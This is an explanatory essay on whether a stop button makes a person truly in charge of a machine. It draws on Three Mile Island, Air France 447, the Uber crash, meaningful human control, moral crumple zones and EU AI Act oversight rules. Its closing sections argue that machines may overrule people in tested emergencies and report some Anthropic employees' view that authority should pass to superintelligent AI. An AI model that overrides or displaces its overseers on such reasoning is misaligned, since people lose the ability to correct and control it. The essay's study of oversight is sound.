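An independent stop circuit lets a person halt a machine whatever its program is doing. Designers and lawmakers often assume that this also puts the person in charge. They seldom write out the reasoning, but it seems to need four premises:

1. A person can stop the robot.
2. That person will know when to stop it.
3. Stopping is acceptable whenever it is needed.
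4. Whoever can do this controls the outcome and can answer for it.

All four are reasonable for a worker beside a factory arm, who can see the arm and reach the button. They are much less secure when a machine is distant, complicated or needed for survival. An order to stop a robot on Mars, for example, may arrive too late.

### Stopping the wrong thing at Three Mile Island

A person who can stop a machine immediately may still be unable to prevent harm. In March 1979, a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut down automatically after maintenance workers accidentally cut off its feedwater. The chain reaction ended, but the fuel kept producing heat, as it does after any shutdown, and a stuck valve let the cooling water drain away. According to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), the core went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of it melted.

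The operators also had the power to stop the emergency pumps, which the automatic system had started and which were protecting the plant. No instrument directly showed how much cooling water there was, so the operators inferred the amount from a tank that happened to stay full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off pumps. They were actively trying to work out what was wrong, so this was not the kind of lapse in attention that occurs in long periods of monitoring.

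### A robot that keeps a crew alive

Suppose a robotic plant makes oxygen for a crew on Mars, and its readings suggest that it is contaminating the air. The crew has three days of oxygen in tanks. If a repair takes two days, they should stop the plant at once. If it takes five, stopping the plant will kill them unless they have another supply, so it may be better to keep breathing slightly contaminated air while they look for a way to repair the plant as it runs.

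The stop button works equally well in both cases, but whether an operator can practically use it depends on the size of the tanks or on having a second plant, neither of which is part of the stop system. The 1980 NASA study raised the same worry about whole societies that come to depend on their machines.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows what can happen when automation that people rely on stops. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight computer also dropped the protection that normally keeps pilots from stalling the aircraft. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The two younger pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft, where they mostly watched the systems. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it.

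The automation that remained made recovery harder. When the angle of attack became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, brought the reading back into range and set off the warning again. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard. The supervisor of a machine like this needs a way to take over its work, and enough practice to do so, more than a way to switch it off.

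### In charge, responsible and blamed

The fourth premise conflates being in charge, being responsible and being blamed. A person is *in charge* of a machine if they can change what it does in time and know enough to choose well. They are *responsible* for an outcome if they had a duty to prevent it and a fair chance to do so, perhaps long before it happened. They are *blamed* if other people hold them at fault, rightly or wrongly.

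A person can have the power to stop a robot without being in charge of it, as happened when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. The car was a modified Volvo whose own safety features would probably have braked in time, but they were disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down shortly before the impact, and police said she had been streaming a television show.

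The driver had a working brake, and stopping the car would have been harmless, so she was partly in charge and responsible for not watching the road. But her power to stop the car did not mean she controlled everything that led to the death, because Uber had chosen to rely on one person's attention to a car that mostly drove itself. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged her in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

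### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats who wanted limits on autonomous weapons argued that people should keep *meaningful human control* over the use of lethal force, but they had no detailed account of what this required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to provide one. It argues that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may lack information or may only press a button when a light comes on. It proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

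The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond, across a range of possible situations, to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies illustrates how a system can fail this condition. It gave the right answers only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that recognised its targets by a similar accident would seem to follow its commander's intentions only until the background changed.

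The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible because the fault traces back to the decision to drink. Similarly, a supervisor who had no time to stop a robot may be responsible for having sent it out.

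The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a *responsibility gap*.

Neither condition requires a stop button. A Mars rover could meet both if its drivers understand it, set its limits well and answer for the results, even though they cannot stop it in time. A system could also fail both conditions even if someone has a working stop button.

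This makes the account useful for distant robots, but it does not ensure that the supervisor is in charge, because the reasons a system tracks need not be the supervisor's own. They may be those of designers or lawmakers, as when a driverless car follows the traffic rules rather than its owner's looser reading of them. A machine could therefore override its supervisor and still count as under human control. It could also do wrong while under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions, but they reply that control is necessary for good behaviour, not sufficient for it.

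Tracking is also hard to test in practice, because it depends on what a system would do in situations that have not arisen, and engineers can try only some of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest setting a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and people who disagree about which reasons matter will also disagree about whether the system meets it.

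### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Elish studied who gets blamed when control is spread among many people and machines. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

| Accident | What the operator could do | What others had done | Who or what took the early blame |
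|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Stop pumps, but not see the water level | Managers had ignored recurring trouble with a clogged filter | Operators |
| Air France 447 | Fly the aircraft, amid confusing warnings | Airbus knew of the icing problem, but this aircraft still had the old sensors | Pilots |
| Uber test car | Brake | Uber relied on the driver with the Volvo's own braking disabled | Safety driver |
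| Therac-25 radiation machine | Very little, because the display wrongly showed that no dose had been given | The manufacturer sold it with faulty software | The computer |

Rules can shift blame onto the human operator. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority over it, however much of the flying a computer does. Under the certification standards, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed if the handover then goes badly.

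The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Elish cites it as a case without a moral crumple zone. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects operators to take the blame mainly when an accident is sudden and heavily publicised, and when they could see that something was wrong.

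A defender of the usual verdicts could reply that the operators made serious mistakes. For more than a minute, the Air France pilots had enough height to recover, and a safety driver who watches television is not doing the job. Elish does not deny this, and agrees that holding people accountable is reasonable and that automation has made flying much safer. But a court cannot work out from the idea of a crumple zone how to divide the blame between a careless operator and a careless designer, and we cannot tell from a few famous accidents how often operators get too much of the blame.

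The idea still counts against the fourth premise. If a company can point to a person with a stop button whenever something goes wrong, it has less reason to give that person the information and time to use it.

### Sheridan's dilemmas

Sheridan himself worried about what supervisory control would do to supervisors. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, an essay from around the end of the 1980s, Sheridan (2020) named four old dilemmas that telerobots made sharper.

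The first tension is between determinism and free will. Engineers like systems with fixed, measurable goals, but as computers take over sensing, acting and even planning, the only job left for the person may be to decide what is good. Supervisors often cannot state their values precisely enough for an engineer to build those values into a machine or test whether the machine serves them.

Another dilemma is between reliability and creativity. Organisations want to eliminate human error, but they keep people in the system because people can improvise, which involves trial and error. Sheridan noted that many analysts of industrial accidents thought operators would have found the problem in time to prevent large mistakes if they had been freer to make small ones. A supervisor who may only follow a procedure or press stop has little of that freedom.

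The dilemma closest to the question of control is between using new technology and preventing the worker's alienation. Sheridan listed six forms that alienation could take:

- The operator loses physical contact with the work.
- The operator's job changes, and with it go old skills and a sense of identity.
- The operator does not understand what the robot will do next, and becomes anxious.
- The operator feels dependent on the machine and inferior to it.
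- The operator feels that the machine is the master.
- The operator abandons responsibility for what the robot does.

Supervision could fail without any technical fault if the supervisor no longer regarded the robot's actions as their concern. They could still stop the robot, but would fail half of the tracing condition. Sheridan recommended education and giving operators a say in whether and how an employer uses such machines. He offered no measurements of alienation, and the operators in his own undersea experiments had found supervision less tiring than steering. But those sessions were short, and alienation might take years to develop.

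Sheridan's fourth dilemma concerned his own profession. Some engineers modelled the human operator objectively, as one more component, while others argued on workers' behalf for better jobs. He thought both views essential and very hard to combine. He ended by asking how far to let the telerobot go, and left the answer to society.

### What the EU asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the version adopted in 2024, turns parts of the four-premise argument into law. It covers *high-risk* systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring and in the safety functions of some products. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

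- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The list covers knowing when to stop the system as well as being able to stop it, and it refers to a safe state because an abrupt halt can do harm. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But without a reserve supply, no stop function could bring the oxygen plant on Mars to a safe state.

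None of this is legally binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

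Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to many robots. The 2026 changes moved machinery out of the Act's main requirements to avoid overlap with the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must instead add requirements to that Regulation that reflect the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### When a machine should overrule a person

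Giving people final control also has drawbacks. At Three Mile Island, the automatic system started the pumps and people switched them off. In normal operation, an Airbus flight computer blocks commands that would stall the aircraft. Modern airliners also have collision-avoidance systems that coordinate evasive manoeuvres with the other aircraft. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that crews follow these systems by default in split-second emergencies, although a pilot can override them, for example when the other aircraft's pilot is clearly overriding theirs.

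Whether a machine should have the last word over a person depends on how often it is right when the two disagree, so being usually right is not enough. Suppose a machine makes the correct yes-or-no choice 99 percent of the time and a person 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 10,000 decisions, only the machine would be right 495 times and only the person 95 times, so the machine would be right in about 84 percent of their disagreements.

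Let *q* be that share, *H* the harm when a mistaken person prevails, and *M* the harm when a mistaken machine prevails. The machine should have the last word if

*q* *H* > (1 − *q*) *M*

If the machine's mistakes and the person's are equally harmful, the machine's decision should prevail because it is more accurate overall. If the machine's mistakes are ten times as harmful, the person's decision should prevail, because the machine would have to be right in more than 91 percent of their disagreements to justify overriding the person.

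The case for letting a machine overrule people is therefore strongest in narrow emergencies that leave no time to think and that engineers have tested thoroughly. The off-switch game supports a similar conclusion for a machine that has good reason to expect human error. But a machine that depends on one set of sensors may act on false readings without detecting the error when they fail, or may hand control back at the worst moment, as on Flight 447. For broad decisions about how people should live, nobody can count the errors, because people disagree about the right answer.

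### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about ceding much broader decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. The argument for doing so resembles the one for collision avoidance. If AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide leads to avoidable deaths. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they think should replace most human driving once statistics show they are safer.

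Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had argued in February for handing decisions to AI where lives or safety were at stake. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

Critics worry that each transfer of authority to machines could make the next one harder to refuse, leading people to give up their agency. They believe people should shape their own future even where a machine might choose better. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

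Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported him as saying that AI must remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that efficiency doesn't justify rule by AI any more than it justifies autocracy. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his previous remarks.

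Altman's and Amodei's stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests, since both say that people should stay in control while their companies automate more work. Amodei's distinction is sensible but may be hard to apply, because an AI system that decides which patients to treat first is both completing a task and deciding how a society shares something scarce.

Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science. They could then keep the legal power to switch off the systems that run these things without knowing when to use it. Amodei also argues for keeping people involved when AI helps to build its successors, because the systems might otherwise improve faster than people can control them. Anthropic said that Claude had already written more than 90 percent of its code in September.
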